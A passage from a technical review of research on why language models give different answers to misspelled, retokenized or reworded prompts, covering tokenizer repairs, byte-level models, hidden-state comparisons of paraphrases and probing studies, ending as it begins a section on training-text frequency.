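| Token healing | 99.1 | 83.2 | 94.1 |
| ByteSampler | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ByteSampler needed about one extra run of the model per prompt. In a harder test, Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random places, usually in the middle of a word, and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. The model was right 29.5% of the time without a repair, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. On Chinese text, Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.8% without a repair, 49.2% with token healing and 52.7% with ByteSampler.

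Both repairs keep the model and the prompt's text the same and change only where the last tokens end, so their success is strong evidence that the token boundary causes these failures, much stronger than the evidence on typing errors. But they act only at the end of a prompt. Altıntaş and colleagues found that token healing and a similar byte-level method helped little on their test, which contains misspellings, misplaced spaces and other variations throughout the text. For example, a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) makes Llama 3.2's tokenizer produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", and a repair at the end of the prompt does not change those tokens.

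### Tokens that training rarely used

Byte-pair encoding also leaves tokens in the vocabulary that rarely appear in tokenized text. The merging process creates "␣includ" as a step toward "␣include" and "␣including". The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer almost never uses it once the longer ones exist. A model learns what a token means mainly from the texts in which it occurs, so it learns little about these rare tokens.

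Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, searched six tokenizers for such leftovers. They looked for tokens that are nearly always merged into longer ones and that have predictable neighbors when they do occur. The second condition keeps useful pieces, such as the prefix "re", from being counted. Leftovers made up 4% (BLOOM) to 10% (Gemma 3) of the tokens made of basic Latin characters, and about 8% in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

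Ordinary text rarely contains these leftover tokens, but a typing error can produce them. "Assembly" is a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" is split into "ass" and the leftover token "sembly". Without any retraining, LiteToken blocks leftover tokens by splitting them into smaller pieces and merging the pieces again without using the leftovers.

Sun and colleagues tested LiteToken on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, each with one edit chosen to produce a leftover token. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the reference answer. With the original tokenizer, the edits lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.98. With LiteToken, the scores fell by 0.82 and 0.29 points.

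Part of this improvement comes from lower scores on the unedited questions. LiteToken raised the smaller model's score on the edited questions only from 79.66 to 80.16 and the larger one's from 83.12 to 83.30. Together with the reported losses, these scores imply that both models did about half a point worse on the unedited questions. Rarely trained tokens therefore seem to account for only a small part of the harm from typing errors, even when researchers choose errors that produce such tokens.

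## What happens when researchers change the tokenization itself

A typing error changes both the letters of a word and the tokens that a model receives for it, so comparing clean and misspelled prompts can't show which change causes the harm. Some researchers separate the two by keeping the text and the model the same and changing only how the text is split into tokens. Others train several models that differ only in their tokenizers, then test them all on the same edits.

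### The same text in different tokens

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on prompts in non-canonical tokenizations, which did not occur in the models' training. For example, the single token "␣cat" might become "␣", "c" and "at". In one condition, the researchers chose at random among all tokenizations finer than the canonical one. In the other, they split the text into single characters.

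Either condition changes the tokens far more than a typing error does. The word "revolution" can be cut in nine places. If the vocabulary contained every possible piece, choosing at random among all the ways to divide the word would make each cut half the time, leaving 5.5 pieces on average. The other words in the prompt are broken up in the same way.

Even so, the models kept most of their performance. The table shows what share of its usual score each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

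| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Random tokenization hurts some models much more than others. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 86.4% to 84.6% and OLMo's from 77.0% to 39.6%. The models that scored higher on ordinary prompts also retained more of their accuracy, though three models are too few to establish a trend. All these figures are net losses, so they don't count any right answers that became wrong but were offset by wrong answers that became right.

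For some tasks, a different tokenization even helped. When the text was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in a word, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest gain came from regrouping digits. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", which lines up the thousands and millions of different numbers. Accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Writing the numbers with commas would produce the same groups of digits, so that superficial change might well improve accuracy through tokenization alone.

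### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models fail this test. Given prompts tokenized into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote text such as "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

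To find out what mattered in that stage, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times with different procedures. After the usual training, 79% of the words in its output were common ones. The model also performed well when a plain "Question: ... Answer:" template replaced the chat format. But the share of common words fell to 7% when the researchers removed all markers between instruction and response, and to 18% when they kept the markers but used them to divide a single passage in two. The model apparently has to learn that the response is a separate turn, which need not continue the style of the prompt.

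Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. In the first, the base model correctly repeated a word given in unusual tokens 91% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 92% of the time. The second test paired a real misspelling with a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models can recover the word, but neither reliably distinguishes unusual tokens from a spelling mistake. A base model then imitates the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model answers in normal English.

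If a model can hardly distinguish a randomly tokenized word from a misspelled one, the experiment is more relevant to real typing errors. A randomly tokenized prompt would then resemble one with a misspelling in almost every word, and Qwen still kept 93% of its score on randomly tokenized prompts.

### Larger losses in other languages

The benchmarks in that study were in English, which makes up much of the text used to build tokenizers and train models. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. Random tokenization lowered scores by an average of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered them by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Llama's 24% loss is about twice its loss on the English benchmarks,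 although the tasks and the random sampling method also differed.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between languages. On a translated version of ARC, Qwen stayed close to its normal accuracy in English even when the text was split into very small pieces, but it declined much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Accuracy tended to fall more in languages that the tokenizer already splits into more tokens per word. The same pattern held among English questions, where each additional token per word in the canonical version cut the odds of a right answer under random tokenization by about two-thirds, after controlling for whether the model had answered the canonical version correctly. English questions usually differ by much less than one token per word, so the effect between typical questions is smaller.

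Finer tokenization also makes a prompt longer, which could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by using only alternative tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters apart from length. They did not separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the amount of training text in each language, and languages with little training text usually have fragmented tokens too. They also left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters in ordinary use, which leaves little for the experiment to change.

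Larger models lost somewhat less. On questions about a passage, the loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On mathematics problems, it fell from 21.1% to 16.2%.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Changing a trained model's tokenization puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for. A model trained with another tokenizer from the start might respond differently to ordinary edits. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite to test this. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture, the same documents in the same order and, as far as the vocabularies allowed, the same initial values. Only the tokenizers differed, and these came from existing models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

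The test consists mainly of 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Native speakers wrote altered versions with the kinds of changes that occur in each language. The researchers measured the relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy on the original questions.

Two of the tokenizers are unusual. ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so a wrong letter in an English word changes only one token. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English, and its design limits how many ways the same word can appear. For example, it treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it.

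| Relative loss of accuracy (%) | ByT5 | TokenMonster | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors, English | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Noise (typing, scanning and spacing errors), English | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Noise, other languages | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| Decorative Unicode letters, English | 53 | 51 | 53 |
| Changed word order, English | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Phrasing like a web search, English | 40 | 26 | 38 |

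Across all the kinds of change in the main comparison, TokenMonster had the smallest average loss, at 17%. The other 13 averaged between 22% and 27%, with ByT5 at 22%.

XGLM's tokenizer is the clearest case of a tokenizer preventing harm. It converts decorative letters to plain ones before dividing the text, so the model never receives the edit. XGLM lost 11% of its accuracy on text with decorative letters, while every other model tested lost more than half. The drawback is that XGLM can't represent or produce these letters when a user wants them.

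TokenMonster's advantage is less clear because its model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76% against an average of 84%. Losing 17% of 76% leaves about 63%, and losing the average 24% of 84% leaves about 64%. This calculation is rough because the averages weight the languages and kinds of change differently, but it suggests that TokenMonster's model answered no more of the altered questions correctly than the other models did on average. ByT5's model had the second-lowest accuracy on the original questions, at 80%.

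Altıntaş and colleagues' test of model size only partly supports their conclusion that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than size does. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. That four-point drop is nearly as large as the range among the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster.

The design has two other limits. The tokenizers differ in several ways, including vocabulary size and the treatment of spaces, so the comparison can't show which feature helps. The models also learned from different amounts of text, because each trained on the same number of tokens. That came to 100 gigabytes for the model using ByT5's tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for the one using Gemma 2's. The second limit is less serious because the researchers trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found similar patterns of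 robustness.

### Code models that work on bytes

Layout matters more in program code than in most prose, and a comparison of code models shows a larger advantage for bytes. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Python code, one with a conventional tokenizer and one on raw bytes. Both were trained on the same number of symbols (tokens or bytes), using about the same amount of compute. Since a token covers 3.7 bytes on average, the model with the tokenizer was trained on 3.7 times as much code.

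The models had to complete a function in each of 164 programming problems. The altered versions differed from the originals in the function's name, the layout, the syntax of the given code or the wording of the description. For each kind of change, a model got credit for a problem only if it solved all five altered versions.

| Training input | Original problems solved (%) | Solved in all altered versions (%) |
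|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Bytes | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| 90% tokens, 10% bytes | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| 90% neural compression, 10% bytes | 30.5 | 19.8 |

The byte-level model did worse on the original problems but better on the altered ones. The models in the last two rows trained mostly on compressed versions of the code, made by either a tokenizer or a small neural network, and partly on raw bytes. During the test they received only bytes. The one trained with the tokenizer matched the conventional model on the original problems and still solved more of the altered ones, so a model that reads bytes doesn't have to do worse on clean prompts.

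Layout changes produced the largest gap. The models that received bytes did almost as well as on the original problems, while the conventional model did much worse. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the spaces, tabs and line breaks at the end of the prompt. Depending on the ending, the byte-level model solved between 26% and 28% of the problems, and the conventional model between 0% and 34%. The conventional model solved none when the prompt ended with two line breaks. Prompts that end partway through a token expose the same weakness, which may account for some of the gap on layout changes in general.

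The advantage did not extend to every edit. Rewriting the syntax of the given code caused a large loss in all four models.

### Training on varied tokenizations

If unfamiliar tokens cause errors, training on many tokenizations of the same text should reduce those errors without a new tokenizer. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of normally tokenized questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped by 29.8 percentage points when the questions were tokenized randomly. When the training questions were also tokenized randomly, the drop shrank to about half a point, and accuracy on normally tokenized questions did not decrease.

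Ghosh and Jyothi got a weaker result with a more general task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using up to 30 tokenizations of each, and tested it in all the languages in their study. In the best version, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% under random tokenization and from 78.3% to 81.8% under canonical tokenization, so the average relative loss hardly changed (8.5% before, 8.6% after). Fine-tuning on thirty identical copies of each question in canonical tokens produced most of the same gain in accuracy, with a relative loss of 9.4%. The varied tokenizations mainly prevented fine-tuning from making the model slightly more sensitive to tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective remedy, but these numbers do not support that. Before fine-tuning, random tokenization reduced Qwen's accuracy much less than that of Steger and colleagues' model, whose task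 depended on letters inside tokens.

Neither experiment changed the text of the questions. Steger and colleagues tested real edits in a smaller experiment. They pretrained two models with 50 million parameters, one on canonical tokens and one on randomly split ones, and tested both on TokSuite's questions. Random splitting raised accuracy on questions with typos from neighboring keys from 29% to 41%, and on historical spellings from 35% to 50%. It lowered accuracy on questions with contractions from 59% to 41%, with similar words from 54% to 46%, and with search-style phrasing from 35% to 24%. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%.

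These models are tiny, and each group contains few questions. The gain on keyboard errors, for instance, is consistent with 17 correct answers out of 41 instead of 12. Still, the tokenization account would predict this pattern, in which accuracy improves for some spelling changes but not for changes of wording.

### Which superficial changes tokenization can explain

The evidence that tokenization causes brittleness is strongest for spacing and layout. Changing the tokenizer or repairing the last token removes much of the harm, and layout changes in code barely affect models that work on bytes.

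Tokenization explains part of the harm from spelling errors, and how much depends on the model and the language. A capable instruction-tuned model loses little performance when every word of an English prompt is split into fragments, so the fragments from one typing error should rarely cause a wrong answer by themselves. They probably matter more for weaker models such as OLMo-2-7B and for languages whose words are already split into pieces. TokSuite also supports a partial role for tokenization. Its model with ByT5's tokenizer lost less than half as much as the average on English spelling errors, but almost as much as the average on the broader group of typing, scanning and spacing errors. ByT5's tokens can't fragment, so the wrong letters must have caused that second loss. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" also made 6 of the 14 TokSuite models answer wrongly,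 although both words are normally single tokens. The model receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning and has to infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

Rewording a prompt mostly leaves tokenization intact. A synonym usually replaces one common token with another, and a new word order rearranges much the same tokens. ByT5's model had close to average losses on word order and search-style phrasing, although it should have lost less than the others if fragmentation were the cause. TokenMonster's smaller loss on search-style phrasing is an exception, but its model also answered fewer questions correctly to begin with. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the roundabout instructions that models followed less often also consist of ordinary words. Few studies directly compare tokenizers on synonyms alone. But when two wordings both reach the model as common tokens in their canonical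 form, any difference in the answers has to arise after tokenization.

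## Whether paraphrases become alike inside the model

Two paraphrases are different token sequences, so their hidden states differ in the early layers. If later layers turned both into the same state, the model would give both the same answer. Wording can therefore change an answer only if some difference between the states remains at the last layer and affects the logits.

### A limit on how far the answer can move

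Liu and Chu argue that language models move paraphrases further apart from layer to layer. They first trained an image classifier, ResNet-101, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Photographs of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers. In the part of the network where this clustering was strongest, tighter clusters correlated with better classification.

They then ask how far apart two wordings can push a language model's output. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for the two wordings at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model finally gives to the correct answer $y$. For states that lie close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

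$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how fast the log probability changes with each number in the state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two such lists can't exceed the product of their lengths:

$$\left| \Delta \log \pi \right| \le \left\| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \right\| \cdot \left\| h_1 - h_0 \right\|$$

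If the bound on the right side were close to zero, both wordings would give the correct answer almost the same probability. Liu and Chu measured this bound in eleven models, using the twelve templates described earlier, and it tended to grow with depth in all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the gradient became smaller in later layers, but the distance between the states grew from almost 0 to about 70. Liu and Chu conclude that the models don't cluster paraphrases, and that this is why paraphrases produce different outputs.

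### What a large bound leaves open

Even when the upper bound is high, the actual change can be small, because it also depends on the angle between the gradient and the difference between the states. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, which would allow one wording to make the answer about 1,100 times as probable as the other. But if the two directions are at right angles, the probability doesn't change at all. In a state of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which would change the probability by only about 12%. Real differences between prompts aren't random, so the angle has to be measured. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that minor edits greatly change how input words interact even when the output stays the same, so a model's internal processing can change without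 affecting its answer.

The expansion is also reliable only for nearby states. Liu and Chu assume that the states are close because the prompts mean the same thing, but their main finding is that the states are far apart. At a distance of 70, the omitted terms may be large, in which case the bound is no longer a strict limit. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

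The bound can rise from layer to layer without the two wordings diverging in their effect. Each prompt has only one final output, so the left side of the inequality is the same number whichever layer the calculation starts from, and a higher bound in a later layer is just looser.

Some evidence connects the bound with brittleness. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs where the model answers a question correctly under one template and wrongly under the other. But the comparison covers only two or three models per family, and these differ in size and in the length of their hidden states, which could affect both measures. All eleven models are small, and several belong to the older GPT-2 and Pythia families.

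### Distance grows when hidden states grow

For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, so the distance between two vectors depended only on their angle and couldn't exceed 2. They mention no such scaling for the language models, and a distance of 70 rules it out. Distances in the language models therefore also depend on the lengths of the hidden states, which grow with depth. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the sum tends to grow when the output points partly in the same direction as that state. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B across the layers it examined. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that length often increases by several orders of magnitude from the first stored vectors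 to the final layers.

Two states can move farther apart while pointing in more similar directions if they also grow longer. The distance between two states of equal length $r$ with an angle $\theta$ between them is $r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$. With a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.90, the distance is 4.5. If the length grows to 100 and the cosine rises to 0.95, the distance is 31.6, about seven times as large.

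The extra length has little effect on the model's computation. In the usual design, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out in formulas, each attention and processing step and the final step that computes the logits first rescale the state to a standard size. If the states at the last layer were ten times as long, the distance between them would be ten times as large, but the gradient would be a tenth as large, so the bound would stay the same. Growing length could therefore explain much of the rise in distance, but probably not the rise in the bound.

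Prompts that ask for different things move apart inside the model even after correcting for the growing length of the states. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compared states under pairs of instructions such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" It divided the squared distance between the states by their squared length, which removes the effect of growth. The result still rose from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. But a model should separate prompts that call for different answers. Liu and Chu would need to report the angles between the states of paraphrases to show whether the model separates those too.

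### Which edits move the state most

Liu and Chu also compared how far different kinds of edits move the model's internal state. In one set of tests, they changed one to three places in the prompt itself, using typing errors, synonyms chosen by GPT-5.4, or small changes to spacing, capitalization and punctuation. In most combinations of model and dataset, typing errors moved the state furthest and synonyms least. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenization.

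That is plausible, but they didn't vary the tokenizer, so the wrong letters themselves could also be responsible. Replacing up to three words is a mild form of paraphrase, so the low rank of synonyms may not extend to rewritten sentences. And because the ranking is by distance, it doesn't show which edits change the most answers.

A second set of tests changed the template. Displacing many of its tokens moved the model's internal state further than displacing a few. In the smaller Qwen1.5 models, replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the state further than replacing one in the first half, but in the 4-billion-parameter version the first half had the larger effect. The paper contradicts itself between the main text and an appendix on whether displaced tokens or synonyms have the larger effect.

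### Forcing two states together

Liu and Chu tested whether the distance causes the difference in output by copying the hidden state for one wording into a run on another, a form of activation patching. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probabilities of the correct answer under the two wordings originally differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The other models and question sets showed the same pattern.

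Some difference remains because later layers also draw on other positions in the prompt, where the two wordings still differ. The experiment confirms that the replaced state carries much of the effect of wording. But it doesn't show that distance is the cause, because the new state also contains whatever the model has already computed about its answer to the other wording. Replacing the final state after the last layer would remove the entire difference in any model, whatever made it brittle. A more specific test would move the state by a fixed distance, once in a direction that affects the answer and once in a direction that doesn't.

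### Evidence that meaning becomes more prominent

Other researchers have found that paraphrases do become more alike, at least in the middle of the network. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They took about 2,000 sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules", and paired each with a paraphrase, such as "The rules must be followed with care". Their measure asks whether sentences that are neighbors in one set have paraphrases that are neighbors in the other:

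$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( r_i^{B} + r_i^{A} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. If sentence $j$ is the nearest neighbor of sentence $i$ among the originals, $r_i^B$ is the rank of $j$'s paraphrase by distance from $i$'s paraphrase, with 1 for the nearest. The rank $r_i^A$ is defined the same way, with originals and paraphrases swapped. $S$ is close to 1 if the neighbors match and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated. Because $S$ uses only ranks, the growing length of the states doesn't affect it.

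Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. But the representations still reflected the form of the sentence. When the researchers kept the word positions separate, sentences with unrelated meanings but the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer.

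Comparisons between languages give similar results. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that translations of the same sentence have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do, especially in the middle layers. In *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), hidden states for reasoning problems in English, Chinese and altered word orders became similar in the final layers. That comparison includes only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, so it can't show whether wrong answers come from states that failed to converge.

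Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested instructions directly. They recorded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden states for 1,920 short stories, once after the model had been asked for the topic and once after it had been asked for the emotion. They then looked for a single rule $f$ that turns the first set of states, $X^A$, into the second, $X^B$. The simplest rule adds the same list of numbers to every state. More flexible ones rotate, stretch or mix the numbers. The score is

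$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\left\| X^B - f(X^A) \right\|^2}{\left\| X^B - X^A \right\|^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the rule does no better than leaving the states alone. To test paraphrases, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the rule to a reworded question about emotion and used it to predict the states under the original question, on stories left out of the fitting. For three rewordings, it did almost as well as a rule fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that also accepts images, the match was close mainly in the deeper layers.

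The rewordings thus have largely the same effect on the hidden states. But the score measures errors relative to the distance between two different tasks, so a difference between paraphrases that is small on that scale could still flip an answer when two options have nearly equal logits. The researchers didn't check whether the rewordings changed the model's answers, and they tested only one dataset for each of the two models.

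### Evidence that the template persists

In smaller models, the format of a prompt can dominate the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a text game about household tasks. It presented the goal, the possible actions and the surroundings in four formats, including one with web-style tags and one in ordinary prose. It measured the similarity of hidden states by their cosine, where 1 means the same direction.

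| Model | Same format, different situations | Different formats, same situation | Different formats, after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.992 | 0.376 | 0.806 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 0.998 | 0.469 | 0.812 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0.995 | 0.552 | 0.940 |

The first two columns describe the models before any training on the game. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play, hardly changed these numbers, even when the training included all four formats. The last column shows the results with an added contrastive objective, which makes the states for the same situation in different formats more similar and those for different situations less similar.

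Aissi and colleagues conclude that the models capture more about the format than about the content. But a model may still be able to tell different situations apart when the cosine between them is 0.99. After training on one format, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of games in that format with cosines still above 0.99, so the small remaining difference evidently contained enough information to choose the right actions.

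For example, suppose the first two numbers in a state depend on the format and the third on the situation. Format A gives (10, 0, 1) in one situation and (10, 0, −1) in another, and the cosine similarity between these states is 0.98. In the first situation, format B gives (0, 10, 1), whose cosine similarity with (10, 0, 1) is only 0.01. The states cluster entirely by format on this measure, yet the third number identifies the situation in both formats.

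The same idea could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. If a template shifts the states for all questions by the same amount in the same direction, paraphrases of a question lie far apart, but the questions within each template keep the same arrangement. Acevedo and colleagues' measure would then still be 1, because it compares neighbors only within each set. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a constant shift explained the largest share of the change between two instructions. However, none of these studies tested whether it also explains the distances Liu and Chu measured.

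A constant shift can still affect the model's answers. The final matrix can turn it into a similar change in the logits on every question, as in the earlier example of a template that always favored option A. This depends on whether later layers remove the shift or carry it through to the logits of the competing answers.

Making the states more alike helped in the text game. In a fifth format not used in training, models trained with the contrastive objective succeeded in 92%, 86% and 76% of games, from the smallest model to the largest. Models trained in all four formats without it succeeded in 77%, 80% and 66%. Sadrieh had less success with a similar method for instruction tuning. It didn't reliably reduce the variation on individual questions, and its effects didn't carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks. Sadrieh found that the method had aligned the states of the expected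 responses rather than those of the prompts, so the failure is stronger evidence against that method than against the idea that similar states would help.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that some edits also disrupt information about content. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the hidden state at the last token. On the original statements from a simple true-or-false dataset, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. In all four model families tested, the probes separated true and false statements less well after typing errors, added punctuation, unusual word order or translation. On MMLU, this happened even for questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark.

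Haller and colleagues trained fresh probes on each kind of altered text, so the decline doesn't come from applying a probe to unfamiliar input. A constant shift can't explain it either, because a fresh probe would adjust to the shift. But the probes read the model's state after a bare statement, without any instruction to judge whether it was true. Some of the information could have been elsewhere, or the model might have worked it out once asked. When the researchers asked Llama whether the statements were true, its judgments deteriorated faster than the probes did.

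### The same task signal at different strengths

Paraphrases may also activate the same components to different degrees. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. When they converted certain heads' outputs into words, a request for Japan's capital gave "cities" and a request for an antonym gave "opposite". Other heads then retrieve the answer.

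In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of the task-describing heads were the same whether the prompt stated the task or only gave examples of it, even though that is a larger change than a paraphrase. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. When the signal from these heads is weak, the model may answer with a loose association instead. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, for instance, it may name *The Blues Brothers*, the film in which the car appears, instead of Dodge.

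Yang and colleagues then took failed prompts and replaced the output of these heads with an amplified average of their output from successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone, although the tasks were mostly simple lookups with one-word answers. For at least some prompts, the model had represented the task, but too weakly to produce the answer.

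### A correct count and a wrong answer

In counting tasks, it can be hard to tell whether a model has the right answer internally. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a list that repeats "apple" ten times and asked how often the word appears. The model answered 14, 8 or the correct 10, depending on how the question was phrased. Each word in the list was a single token, so the errors can't come from words being split into several tokens.

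Venkatesh applied the model's last step to the states around layer 26, near the end of the network, to see which number each state made most likely.

| Phrasing of the request | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Count the number of times ...") | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 8 | 10 |
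| Simplified version | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under the original phrasing, the state favored the correct number until the small network in layer 26 changed it to 14. The model also answered correctly when the words were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly, but that a late component triggered by the format overwrites it.

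The reading of 10 is weaker evidence than it seems. With the original phrasing, the state before layer 26 also favored 10 for lists of eleven and twelve words, 8 for nine words and 6 for seven. Of the five list lengths reported, it matched the correct count only for ten words. Linear probes give better support, since they recovered the count at that layer with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. But a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probes might have detected prompt length instead of a count the model could use.

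Removing the suspected component didn't restore the right answer either. With the small network in layer 26 switched off, the model still answered 14 for the list of ten. When Venkatesh replaced the network's output with an average taken from lists of different words, the answer became 11. Both changes raised the logit of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Layer 26 therefore contributes to the error, but other parts of the model must too.

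In the "how many" version, layer 26 also pushed the logits toward 14, but by 1.06 points compared with 1.75 under the original phrasing, and 10 stayed ahead. The table gives only the leading number at each stage, not the size of its lead. Two phrasings can therefore have the same leading answer inside the model and still produce different final answers, if that answer has a smaller lead under one phrasing or a later layer pushes harder against it.

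## How common a wording was in the training text

A model can answer two paraphrases differently even when both consist of ordinary tokens. One proposed explanation is that models handle a wording better when it appeared more often in their pretraining text.

Next-token training makes this plausible. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its total error over every token of the training text. A phrase that occurs a million times counts toward that total a million times, so learning what follows it reduces the total far more than learning what follows a phrase that occurs ten times. The explanation also assumes that what the model learns from common wordings carries over only partly to rare ones. If the model treated the rare phrase as equivalent to the common one, the imbalance would do no harm.

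### Perplexity in place of counts

Most prompts are too specific to count. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training text of the language model OPT for 108 prompts that ask for the topic of a news article. Only 9 of them occurred word for word. The researchers therefore used perplexity as a substitute. For a text $x$ of $K$ tokens, it is

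$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A low perplexity may mean that the training text contained many similar passages.

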